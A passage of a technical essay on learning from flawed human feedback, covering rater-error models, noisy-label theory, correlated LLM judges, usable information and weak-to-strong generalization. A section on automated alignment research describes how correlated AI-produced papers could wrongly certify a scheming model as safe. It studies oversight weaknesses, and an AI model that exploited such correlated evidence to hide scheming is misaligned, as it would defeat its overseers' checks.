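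The theory describes each behaviour by a list of features. Let λ be the features' actual strengths and ε the strengths the evaluator believes they have. The evaluator gives each feature a weight, and the learner does not know the vector of weights, R. The true value of the behaviour is the weighted sum ⟨λ,R⟩, while the feedback is ⟨ε,R⟩. The learner uses ε to work out the weights from the feedback, then applies them to λ.

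One of their examples concerns computer code, with features that include validity and security vulnerabilities. Suppose an evaluator gives a valid block of code a score of 1 because they missed its vulnerability, then gives another valid block −4 because they noticed one. If the two blocks look the same to the evaluator in every other way, a vulnerability must have a weight of −5. The learner can now correct the first score from 1 to −4. The corrected score reflects the person's values more accurately than the original feedback did, although all the learner's information about those values came from feedback.

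The method fails if the evaluator never notices vulnerabilities. Every weight on vulnerabilities then fits the feedback equally well, including a positive one, so the learner may conclude that the evaluator likes them. Lang and Forré show that the remaining ambiguity consists of exactly those changes to the weights that would alter the true value of some behaviour without altering the feedback. The ambiguity disappears if every true list of feature strengths is a linear combination of lists that the evaluator believed. The evaluator can therefore miss many instances of a flaw but must recognize it sometimes, unless the learner has other information about the weights.

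The modeller must know in advance which features matter to the evaluator, how strongly each is present in any behaviour, and what the evaluator believed in each case. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can, and if its own ambiguity is zero. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a capable AI model. A second version of the AI model would stand in for the evaluator, perhaps prompted to think like a typical human or taken from an earlier stage of training. The learner would fit the ratings using the second version's representations, then apply the result to the first version's representations.

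The paper contains no experiments, and Lang and Forré call the construction of the evaluator's beliefs their "most precarious assumption". The proposal is simplest when the evaluator's only limitation is that they couldn't see part of the behaviour. Then the reward model should receive only what the evaluator saw while it learns from the ratings, and the complete behaviour afterwards.

### Where the model of the rater comes from

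A sceptic can object that a model of the rater's errors is extra information, which the learner has to get from somewhere. Ratings alone are often not enough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves that comparisons can't separate what raters value from how closely they looked and which option they favour by default. Suppose raters prefer output 1 to output 2 with log-odds of 1. Output 1 may be one unit better, if raters pay full attention and have no default. Or it may be one unit *worse*, if raters have a default worth two units in its favour, perhaps because it is longer. Both explanations fit the data exactly, so more comparisons of the same kind won't tell them apart.

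The objection is correct, and the bound with W already includes this information. But a learner can get the information without better labels for every question. Specialists could check 100 of the medical summaries, find about 20 mislabelled, and notice that all of those report relative risks. Some methods for training strong models on weak models' labels estimate the pattern of errors during training. Pretraining text also contains a lot about the mistakes people make.

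Response times are another source of information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried about 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference between the bars, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that a rater missed, although judging angles is much simpler than judging an AI system's answers.

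The model of the errors also has to be fairly accurate. Signal B is wrong 20% of the time, and the list of its errors may itself be wrong at random about some occasions. In that case, a learner guessing the bit does better with B and the list than with A only if the list is wrong less than 10% of the time. If the list is wrong 20% of the time, the learner does no better than by following B alone.

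Developers can measure that accuracy where specialists can check the answers. They can't measure it directly for outputs that no person can evaluate, so they would have to assume that raters make the same kinds of mistakes on those outputs as on the ones specialists can check. Scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, is meant to address these cases.

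## Why a limit on information is not a limit on accuracy

A model trained on labels that are right 80% of the time can itself be right more often than that, even with no prior knowledge. Fano's inequality gave the 80% limit for a guess based on a single label. A trained model depends on all the labels, and the data processing inequality limits only what training can extract from them together. For example, if five raters who are each right 80% of the time label the same summary, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time.

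A label on one summary can also be evidence about others, provided that the same rule decides many cases. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible rules for telling accurate summaries from inaccurate ones, and any two of them disagree about half the summaries. Identifying the true rule takes about 10 bits, or at least 36 labels at 0.28 bits each. A model that knows the true rule is right about every summary, including the ones the raters misjudged. This violates no theorem, because all 10 bits about the rule came from the file.

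### Learning from randomly wrong labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, explained why fitting partly wrong labels can lead to the right rule. In their model, each label is wrong with the same probability η, which is less than one half, and the errors are independent of the case and of one another. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a rule is wrong about a fraction d of the cases, it disagrees with a label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens at the rate

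d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with 20% of the raters' labels. A rule that is wrong about a tenth of the summaries disagrees with 26%. No rule has a lower expected rate of disagreement than the true one. The learner doesn't need to know the raters' error rate, η, because it can estimate it from the lowest rate of disagreement among the candidates.

As η approaches one half, the gap between the true rule and the other rules shrinks, and the learner needs more labels to detect it. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that if labels are wrong with probability 1/2 − Δ, the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/Δ², and that no method can do much better. For the 1,000 candidate rules, a standard probability bound shows that each of the following numbers of labels is enough to keep the chance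 of choosing a wrong rule below 1 in 5,000.

| Chance that a label is wrong | Information per label | Labels that are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 150 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 1,560 |
| 49% | 0.0003 bits | 158,000 |
| 50% | 0 | No number |

The number of labels needed to find the true rule rises about as fast as the information per label falls, so a learner with enough labels can still find the rule unless they carry no information at all. Finding the rule also takes computation. Angluin and Laird proved that minimizing disagreements with the labels is NP-complete even for a very simple class of rules, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works.

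Raters may also err more in one direction than the other. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) studies errors whose probability depends only on the true answer. Suppose raters reject 10% of accurate summaries and approve 60% of inaccurate ones. Most inaccurate summaries then have the wrong label, and a learner that predicts the most likely label will call everything accurate. But raters approve 90% of accurate summaries and only 60% of inaccurate ones, so the learner can still separate the two by calling a summary accurate only when its predicted chance of approval is above 75%, instead of 50%. This works whenever the two error rates add up to less than 100% and the learner has good estimates of them.

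Their other method changes the penalties used in training. If raters are wrong 20% of the time whichever label is correct, the learner receives a penalty of 4/3 for each disagreement with a label and −1/3 for each agreement. The average penalty is then 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, just as with perfect labels. The penalties become larger and more variable as the sum of the two error rates approaches one, so the learner again needs more data to compensate for noise. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the training labels corrupted, their methods achieved more than 88% accuracy.

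### Improving an estimate without new information

A learner can sometimes improve on one rater's answers without more labels. Suppose a rater scores the quality of many summaries. True quality has a variance of 1 around the average, and the rater's errors add independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The raw scores therefore have a mean squared error of 1. Moving every score halfway towards the average reduces this to 0.5, of which 0.25 comes from the remaining noise and 0.25 from halving the real differences in quality.

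Statisticians call this shrinkage. It is reversible, so the new scores contain exactly as much information about quality as the old ones. They are more accurate because an unusually high score is usually partly luck. The learner has to know roughly how noisy the rater is, which it could find out from summaries the rater scored twice.

Blackwell's theorem is consistent with this. Under the independence premise, it guarantees that someone who makes the best possible use of the original scores could do at least as well as the model, but accepting each score as it stands is usually not the best use.

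### Why the learner needs inductive bias

Restricting the learner to 1,000 candidate rules was already a strong inductive bias. If every pattern of answers were a candidate, some patterns would match every label in the file, including the wrong ones, and those patterns would include every possible combination of answers on the remaining summaries.

The no-free-lunch theorem makes this exact. Averaged over all possible yes/no problems, every learner has the same accuracy on unseen examples, 50%. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) attribute the proof to Wolpert and Schaffer in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. For example, three summaries with yes/no labels have eight possible patterns of answers. Perfect labels for two summaries rule out six patterns, and the remaining two give opposite answers for the third summary. If all eight patterns were equally likely at the start,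 the learner can only guess the third answer.

The theorem therefore also assumes independence, because under a uniform prior over targets, **the answers to unseen cases are independent of the answers to seen ones**. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) identifies this as the key to the proof and shows how strange it is. After a thousand years of blue skies, a uniform prior over sky colours would still make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

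*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target. Roughly, a learner does well if it favours the kinds of targets that actually occur. Goldblum and colleagues argue that modern neural networks do this, because they favour patterns with short descriptions and such patterns are common in real data. These patterns are rare under a uniform prior, since at most one in 2⁹⁹ of the possible sequences of 1,000 yes/no answers has a description 100 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

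In experiments, networks designed for image recognition generalized well on tables of data about clicks and airline delays. Even language models with random initial weights assigned higher probability to simple sequences. A network can therefore have a useful inductive bias before any pretraining, although its random weights carry no information about medicine.

A preference for simple rules protects a learner from random errors, because no simple rule fits them. It protects the learner much less from the systematic errors that worried Yudkowsky, because a rule that reproduces the raters' mistakes may be almost as simple as the correct rule.

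### Raters who share mistakes

The optimistic results so far all assume that errors are independent. Suppose n raters estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. Independent raters would have a variance of σ²/n, so the panel is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits this formula to Kish. At a correlation of 0.1, ten raters are worth about 5, a hundred are worth about 9, and no number of raters is worth more than 10. The limit is always 1/ρ.

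Developers now often use language models as raters, and Kohli measured how independent the models' errors are. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli calculated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had the same error rates but were independent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

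Better models don't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found stronger correlation among accurate models, but found that using models from different developers made little difference. On one set of comparisons, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On the same comparisons, five weaker open-weight models, each prompted in two ways to make ten judges, were equivalent to about 3.8 independent ones.

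The majority vote of the three strong models was nevertheless right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten weaker judges if ties count as errors. The formula measures how much averaging reduces variance, not how often a majority is right. In the following examples, each rater is right 80% of the time and any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1. Under the formula, such a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 10 independent raters, whose majority would be right about 98% of the time.

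| How the errors are related | Accuracy of a very large panel's majority |
| --- | --- |
| Each rater errs 33% of the time on half the questions and 7% of the time on the rest | 100% |
| On a tenth of the questions, all the raters copy one person | 98% |
| Each rater errs 60% of the time on one question in eleven and 16% of the time on the rest | 91% |

Optimists who cite a low average correlation haven't shown that a large panel will be reliable, because there may still be questions that most raters get wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable.

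### Errors that depend on the case

Angluin and Laird describe how the least-disagreement method can fail when some cases are harder than others. In their example, 10% of cases are of one kind and 90% are of another, and the right answer is yes for both. Labels are wrong 60% of the time for the rare kind and 48% of the time for the common kind. Fewer than half the labels are wrong overall, so the true rule disagrees with only 49.2% of them. But a rule that gives no for only the rare kind disagrees with 47.2%, so the learner will prefer it, and more labels will make that choice more certain.

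The same failure occurs with the raters who misjudge summaries that report a relative risk, which make up a fifth of the total. A learner that fits their labels perfectly will copy their mistakes and be right 80% of the time. The team member's figure is correct here, but because the learner has no information about which summaries the raters misjudge, not because the labels contain too little information.

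Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *Label Noise*. They define the signal for each input as how strongly its noisy labels favour the right answer, compared with perfect labels. The signal is zero wherever the most likely label is wrong. If the signal may be weak or absent for a fraction ε of the cases, then in the worst case a learner of yes/no answers has at least ε/2 more error than the best possible classifier, however many labels it has. For the relative-risk summaries, this minimum is 10%, and a learner could achieve it by guessing at random on exactly those summaries. A learner that ignores the noise has at most about ε of extra error, or 20%, once it has enough labels. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) also derives a lower bound proportional to the noise level.

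These floors apply to learners that have only the noisy labels and must handle every problem the definition allows. Zhu and colleagues say that additional assumptions could overcome their floor. Their practical method adds information from outside the noisy labels by training a simple classifier on features that a network had learned from unlabeled images. It achieved the best results to date on a benchmark of noisy image labels.

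### Chess players and their blunders

In one chess experiment, a model learned from people's games and then played better than any of those people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on records of human games from the website Lichess, limiting each model to games by players rated below 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models learned to predict the next character in the record and never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

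The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. At a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator chooses each move as often as the players did. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their idealized setting, such a model can't beat the best player it learned from, because its expected performance is the average of all the players'. Near a temperature of zero, the model almost always chooses the most likely move. This amounts to a majority vote among the players, so when they blunder in different ways, the others outvote each blunder.

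At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1,000 and below 1,300 both played at a rating of about 1,500. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the 1,000-limit model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than five points in a few positions.

The model trained on players below 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers' explanation is that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2,000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Moves in the 1,500 dataset were less varied in common positions, which fits the theory. This doesn't establish the cause, because the experiments did not change the variety of moves separately from the rating limit.

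The study compares each model with the best individual player, so it doesn't show that a model can exceed what all the games together convey. Zhang and colleagues claim only that their models removed errors, not that the models found ideas beyond those of human experts.

A follow-up by Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made the independence explicit. The researchers invented facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew only some of them and held randomly drawn false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on text from 100 experts, each correct on 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. A vote can succeed with such poor experts because their wrong answers are spread over many possibilities. If most of them shared one misconception, the vote would select it.

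Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions. They found that a model can still outperform every expert if people write mainly about what they know, so that a lawyer writes more about law than a chemist does. But this replaces one assumption about the data with another, that the most common answer comes from people who know the subject. On some subjects, the most prolific writers may be the most mistaken.

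### Correlated evidence about AI safety

Independence also matters when researchers combine many studies into one judgment. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider plans to have AI agents do the research that shows whether the next generation of agents is safe. In their example, ten papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If all ten depend on the same mistaken view of how such models behave, they may all be wrong.

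Suppose that a safe model always gives a favourable result, and that a scheming one does so a third of the time. Someone who starts with even odds and treats favourable results from ten papers as independent will put the odds at 59,000 to 1 in favour of safety. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the view these papers share is false, and that if it is, every paper will report a favourable result whether the model is safe or scheming. The odds are then only about 20 to 1, and more papers that depend on the same view cannot raise them above that.

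Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make the problem worse, because copies of one model share weights and training data and can produce far more papers than people can compare. Measuring correlations between pairs of papers would not be enough, since groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated, as with Tulsiani's two coins and the record of whether they differ.

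The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, but Kohli's nine judges show the same failure on questions with known answers. According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing methods of scalable oversight don't solve this problem. These methods break a hard judgment into easier parts and then combine the answers. Combining them is simple if the parts form a deductive argument, but much harder if each part is a probability and the errors are correlated in unknown ways. Researchers could rely on a few key papers instead, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them, which might be another AI agent. The paper proposes several experiments, including a test of whether AI agents can make accurate predictions about sets of correlated events.

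## Questions whose answers can be computed rather than told

Shared mistakes harm a learner that has to infer answers from people's judgments, but a learner can work out some answers for itself. Suppose raters mark answers to multiplication problems as right or wrong, and they all make mistakes on problems that involve carrying. A model that can multiply doesn't need their labels to find the correct answers.

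The data processing inequality still holds here, but it no longer limits accuracy. Let Q be the question, in this case two numbers and a proposed product. Q settles whether the product is right, so an ideal reasoner who has read it has no uncertainty left, and H(Y*|Q) = 0. Conditioning the inequality on Q gives

I(Y*;Θ|Q) ≤ I(Y*;S|Q) = 0.

A model can answer perfectly even though the feedback carries no information about the answer. The numbered argument fails at step 1, the claim that the feedback leaves some uncertainty about the target, because there was no uncertainty to begin with. Leaving Q out of the notation doesn't save the argument, because a trained model sees the question before it answers, and its accuracy therefore depends on Θ and Q together.

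People can be uncertain about arithmetic. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about the consequences of what one already believes. Standard probability theory can't represent it. As *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, a reasoner whose probabilities obey the rules of logic can't be uncertain about a logical fact, so one that is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must also be certain of every theorem. Shannon's measures use probabilities that obey these rules, so they describe an observer with unlimited computing power.

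*Logical Induction* (2016) studies reasoners with limited computing power. They assign probabilities to conjectures before a slower process, such as mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs, settles them. For such a reasoner, a good mathematician's opinion on an unproved conjecture is useful evidence even though I(Y*;S|Q) is zero, because feedback on questions of this kind saves computation.

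### Information that is present but unusable

Encrypted text shows how much the two kinds of observer can differ. Suppose a hospital encrypts its doctors' notes with RSA, a standard method, and publishes the public key. The key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the notes, and finding them takes only computation. So for someone who has the public key, the encrypted notes have exactly as much mutual information with the patients' diagnoses as the plain notes do, even though in practice nobody could predict a diagnosis from the encrypted notes.

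The hospital's public key determines the private one, so the private key can in principle be computed from it. But with the company's two rating forms, the file of answers was useless without the record of who received which form, and no amount of computation could recover that record from the file.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the RSA example to motivate a measure that depends on the observer. A predictor f takes an observation x and gives a probability to each possible value y of the target. Let V be the set of predictors that the observer can use. The uncertainty that remains after observing X is the lowest average surprise that these predictors can reach:

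H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f[x](y)], over all f in V.

H_V(Y) is the corresponding figure when the predictors see no observation. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, processing the data can increase the usable information. Suppose a learner has both the file of answers and the record of forms, and the raters are always right. It then has one bit of Shannon information about whether each summary is accurate. But suppose V contains only predictors that multiply each of the two columns by a weight, add the results and convert the sum into a probability. The best of these gives every summary a 50% chance of being accurate, so the usable information is zero. If a third column records whether the first two match, predictors of the same kind can get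 arbitrarily close to certainty. This raises the usable information to one bit, while the Shannon information remains one bit.

Processing helps here only because it performs a step that the predictors in V can't. If V included predictors that compare the two columns, the third column would add nothing.

The choice of V therefore matters a great deal. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) objects that V can limit how long a predictor takes to run but not how long someone takes to find it. If V contains every fast program, it contains one that has the hospital's private key written into it. The encrypted notes then count as usable, although nobody outside the hospital could find that program.

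### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues published their own measure in January 2026. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)].

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. When their sum is minimized, the first term is the epiplexity, the amount of structure an observer with that much computing time can extract. The second is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that observer still can't predict. The formal definition still allows the program that contains the private key, with the key's length counted in the program's length, but the researchers' practical estimates also count the computation spent on training.

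The measure is meant to resolve a paradox. In Shannon's theory, a deterministic transformation can't increase the information in its input. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is the output of a short algorithm applied to the rules of the game. By Shannon's definition, it learned almost nothing, yet its network stores megabytes of information about chess.

The paradox disappears once the observer's computing time is limited. A pseudorandom generator might stretch a few hundred random bits into a million, but the Shannon entropy of the output is still a few hundred bits. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if the generator is secure, the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length and its epiplexity is close to a constant. To the limited observer, the output therefore looks random and contains almost nothing to learn.

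Other computations create structure. The researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. At each step, a cell's new state depended on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving as training continued, and the epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and take the same time to run, so neither a program's length nor its running time indicates how much a model can learn from its output.

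Predicting text can require skills that writing it did not, which bears on whether a model trained on human text can surpass the people who wrote it. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the name on the last page has to infer the murderer from the clues. Finzi and colleagues tested a simple version of this. They generated sequences of eight symbols from a table of probabilities, then showed models part of the table followed by the sequence. The models learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence, which the generating program never did. This is consistent with Shannon's limit, because the sequence contained evidence about those probabilities.

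Epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its value. In one experiment, chess games had higher epiplexity when the final position was written before the moves instead of after them. After further training, models trained on the position-first games were better at evaluating positions but no better at chess puzzles. The distinction matters more for human feedback, because raters' mistakes are also structure when they follow a complicated pattern.

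### Does the information come from the choice of function?

Nottingham, who replied to the supposed counterexamples to the data processing inequality, also rejects the encryption example. Nottingham argues that someone who tried every possible key would get many meaningless outputs and would need to know the language to recognize the real message. They would also need to know how to carry out the search. On this view, the choice of processing function supplies the missing information.

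The first point holds for a simple cipher that replaces each letter with another. It fails for RSA with a known public key, because someone who has found two candidate primes can multiply them and compare the result with the key. This check works whatever language the notes are in.

The second point is true but doesn't explain the gain. A function chosen from N candidates can carry at most log₂ N bits about the target, so a 1,000-byte decryption program can supply at most 8,000 bits, however long the notes are. If the programmer never saw the notes, the program supplies none. It contributes a way of using computing time, which Shannon's measures don't count.

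The objection is much stronger when the function was learned from data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, give the example of BERT, a pretrained language model whose internal representations of a sentence are often more useful than the sentence itself. Some of that advantage comes from BERT's training text, which belongs in W.

Pimentel and Cotterell also prove that no amount of processing lets an agent extract more information from a signal than Shannon's mutual information, provided that the agent's belief before seeing the signal is at least as close to the truth as the average of its beliefs afterwards.

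### Rules in place of raters

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), learned from the rules of the game instead of labels. It started with a randomly initialized network and no human games. For each position, the network gives every move a probability and predicts the result. A search uses these estimates to explore continuations and choose a move. At the end of each game, the rules determine a score of 1, 0 or −1. Training adjusts the network to predict that score and to imitate the search.

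After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero needed no labels because the rules of chess already determine which moves are best. But it needed a great deal of computation, including 5,000 specialized processors to generate the games.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. One model both invents programming tasks and solves them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code checks both the task and the solution. The model receives no reward for inventing a task that it always or never solves, and otherwise receives more for harder tasks. This training raised the average mathematics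 scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, although all the training tasks concerned code.

The "zero" refers only to the training tasks. Unlike AlphaZero, these models had already been pretrained on human text, and larger models improved more. The result shows that a model can improve without human labels, but not that it can do so without that pretraining.

Self-training is less reliable when nothing checks the answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied loops in which a model writes questions, answers each several times and treats its most frequent answer as correct. In the paper's test, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

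They also use the data processing inequality to prove that no such loop can add information about the capability the model is trying to acquire. If P_t is the model's parameters after round t and X is the capability, then

I(P_{t+1};X) ≤ I(P_t;X).

The proof treats X as a random variable. But if X is skill at mathematics, the right answers are not random, so both sides of the inequality are zero, and it predicts neither the rise in accuracy nor the fall. Wang and colleagues say that their theorem does not apply to verification against the truth because it comes from outside the loop. However, a proof checker is a fixed program that could be put inside the loop, where the theorem would still hold and the model could still improve.

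Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain the rise better in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. Models are often better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one, so a model can generate many answers, select those it rates highest and train on them. This makes knowledge it already has easier to use. Huang and colleagues call this "sharpening" and describe it as computational rather than statistical. It works only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks correctness, which is why an independent checker is valuable.

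### A proof too long to read

Mathematical proof checking is the clearest case of such a checker. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

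The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled it, and several independently written programs had checked it. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check of the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend found no errors.

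People still had to judge whether the formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because a checker can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement. Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. People didn't have to judge the 17 million lines of proof or understand the argument first. Two days after the release, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument still left the main inequality unproved.

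### What the question leaves open

A doctor can't use a proof checker to find out whether a particular patient would accept more pain in exchange for a longer life. Two patients with the same illness and options may want different things, so the answer doesn't follow from the question. If half of such patients would accept the pain, the question leaves one bit of uncertainty, and the information to resolve it has to come from the feedback or from prior knowledge.

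Many facts about the world are also contingent in this way, but learning them doesn't always require human raters. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* distinguishes a system that needs little human labour from one that is cut off from outside evidence. The first could read instruments and run its own experiments. But to learn what a patient wants, it would still need evidence from people, and even unlimited observations of behaviour may leave some preferences undetermined.

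A model can still compute the consequences of what people have said. If a patient wants to attend a wedding in June and refuses any drug that causes drowsiness, a model can work out which treatment schedules satisfy both conditions. It may find one that neither the patient nor the doctor had considered.

A single rating often mixes questions a model can answer by computation with questions whose answers it must be told. Suppose a rater prefers one medical summary to another because its percentages match the article and it mentions side effects first. A model with the article can check the percentages itself and, with more computation, can check them better than the rater. But no amount of computation on the article will show whether a particular patient wants to read about side effects first, because that depends on the patient.

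## Theorems on students that outperform weak teachers

A model that can check a summary's percentages better than its raters may still copy their mistakes, because training rewards agreement with their labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model (the student) trains on labels from a weaker model (the teacher) but avoids copying at least some of the teacher's mistakes, and becomes more accurate than the labels. The teacher stands in for people who have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. OpenAI researchers reported the effect in 2023, with GPT-4 as the student and a GPT-2-level model as the teacher.

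The results on random label noise don't explain how a student can outperform a weak teacher. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a trained teacher always gives the same input the same label, so no random process corrupts the labels. Theorists have therefore looked for other reasons why a student might not copy its teacher's mistakes.

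### Mistakes the student can't represent

In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) consider a student that keeps its pretrained features and trains only a final layer that combines them. The models predict numbers, and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. The functions the student can learn must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Linear combinations of fixed features meet this condition.

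Suppose that the target is in this set and that training finds the function in the set closest to the teacher. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student and the teacher.

For example, let a point in the plane represent the quality scores of two summaries, and measure error by adding up the squared errors instead of averaging them. The true scores are (0, 0) and the teacher predicts (1, 2). The student can produce only points on the horizontal axis, so the closest it can get to the teacher is (1, 0). The teacher's error is 1 + 4 = 5, the misfit is 4, and the student's error is 1.

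This is Pythagoras's theorem, because the target, the student and the teacher form a right triangle. If the student's set has edges, the angle at the student can be obtuse, and the student then does better than the formula guarantees. For example, a student limited to the part of the axis between −0.5 and 0.5 ends up at (0.5, 0). Its error is 0.25, while the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 0.75.

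The extra accuracy comes from prior knowledge. Confining the student to the axis builds in the fact that the second score is 0, which the teacher got wrong. If the true scores were (0, 2), the same teacher would have an error of 1 and the same student an error of 5. The misfit would still be 4, but it would equal the loss of accuracy. Charikar and colleagues saw this in experiments on synthetic data when they swapped the two models' roles. It also happened without a swap when they gave both models little pretraining data, because the larger network then learned worse features than the smaller one. A large misfit therefore shows that the student differs from its teacher, but not which of them is closer to the truth.

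They also proved a version for targets slightly outside the student's set, with an error term that grows with the square root of the distance. The effect of this term is visible in their experiments on predicting properties of molecules. On one dataset, they trained eight students, each on a different teacher's labels. Each student's error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit by between 0.04 and 0.17, so the exact theorem did not hold there. The teacher's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing a student, since the student with the lowest value (0.90) also had the lowest true error (1.07). But calculating it requires some correct labels to measure the teacher's true error.

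*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to many other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the usual one for classification. It also weakens the convexity condition by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

In the plane, the student kept the teacher's horizontal error of 1. More labels from the same teacher won't remove this error, because the student can represent it. A student that could reach every point in the plane would copy the teacher exactly. The theorem therefore requires a student flexible enough to represent the target but not the teacher's mistakes. This condition is worrying for human feedback because, if raters' errors are regular and easy to describe, as Yudkowsky argued, a capable language model can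 probably represent them too.

### Mistakes surrounded by correct labels

Lang and colleagues allow for a student that could fit most of the teacher's mistakes, but only by getting other cases wrong. In their main example, the teacher is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and gives no label otherwise.

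The rule mislabels a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time, but correctly labels a paraphrase that calls it a horrible waste of time. Suppose a wrongly labelled review has nine correctly labelled paraphrases, and the student gives all ten the same answer. That answer must disagree with either the one wrong label or the nine correct ones, and training favours disagreeing with the wrong one.

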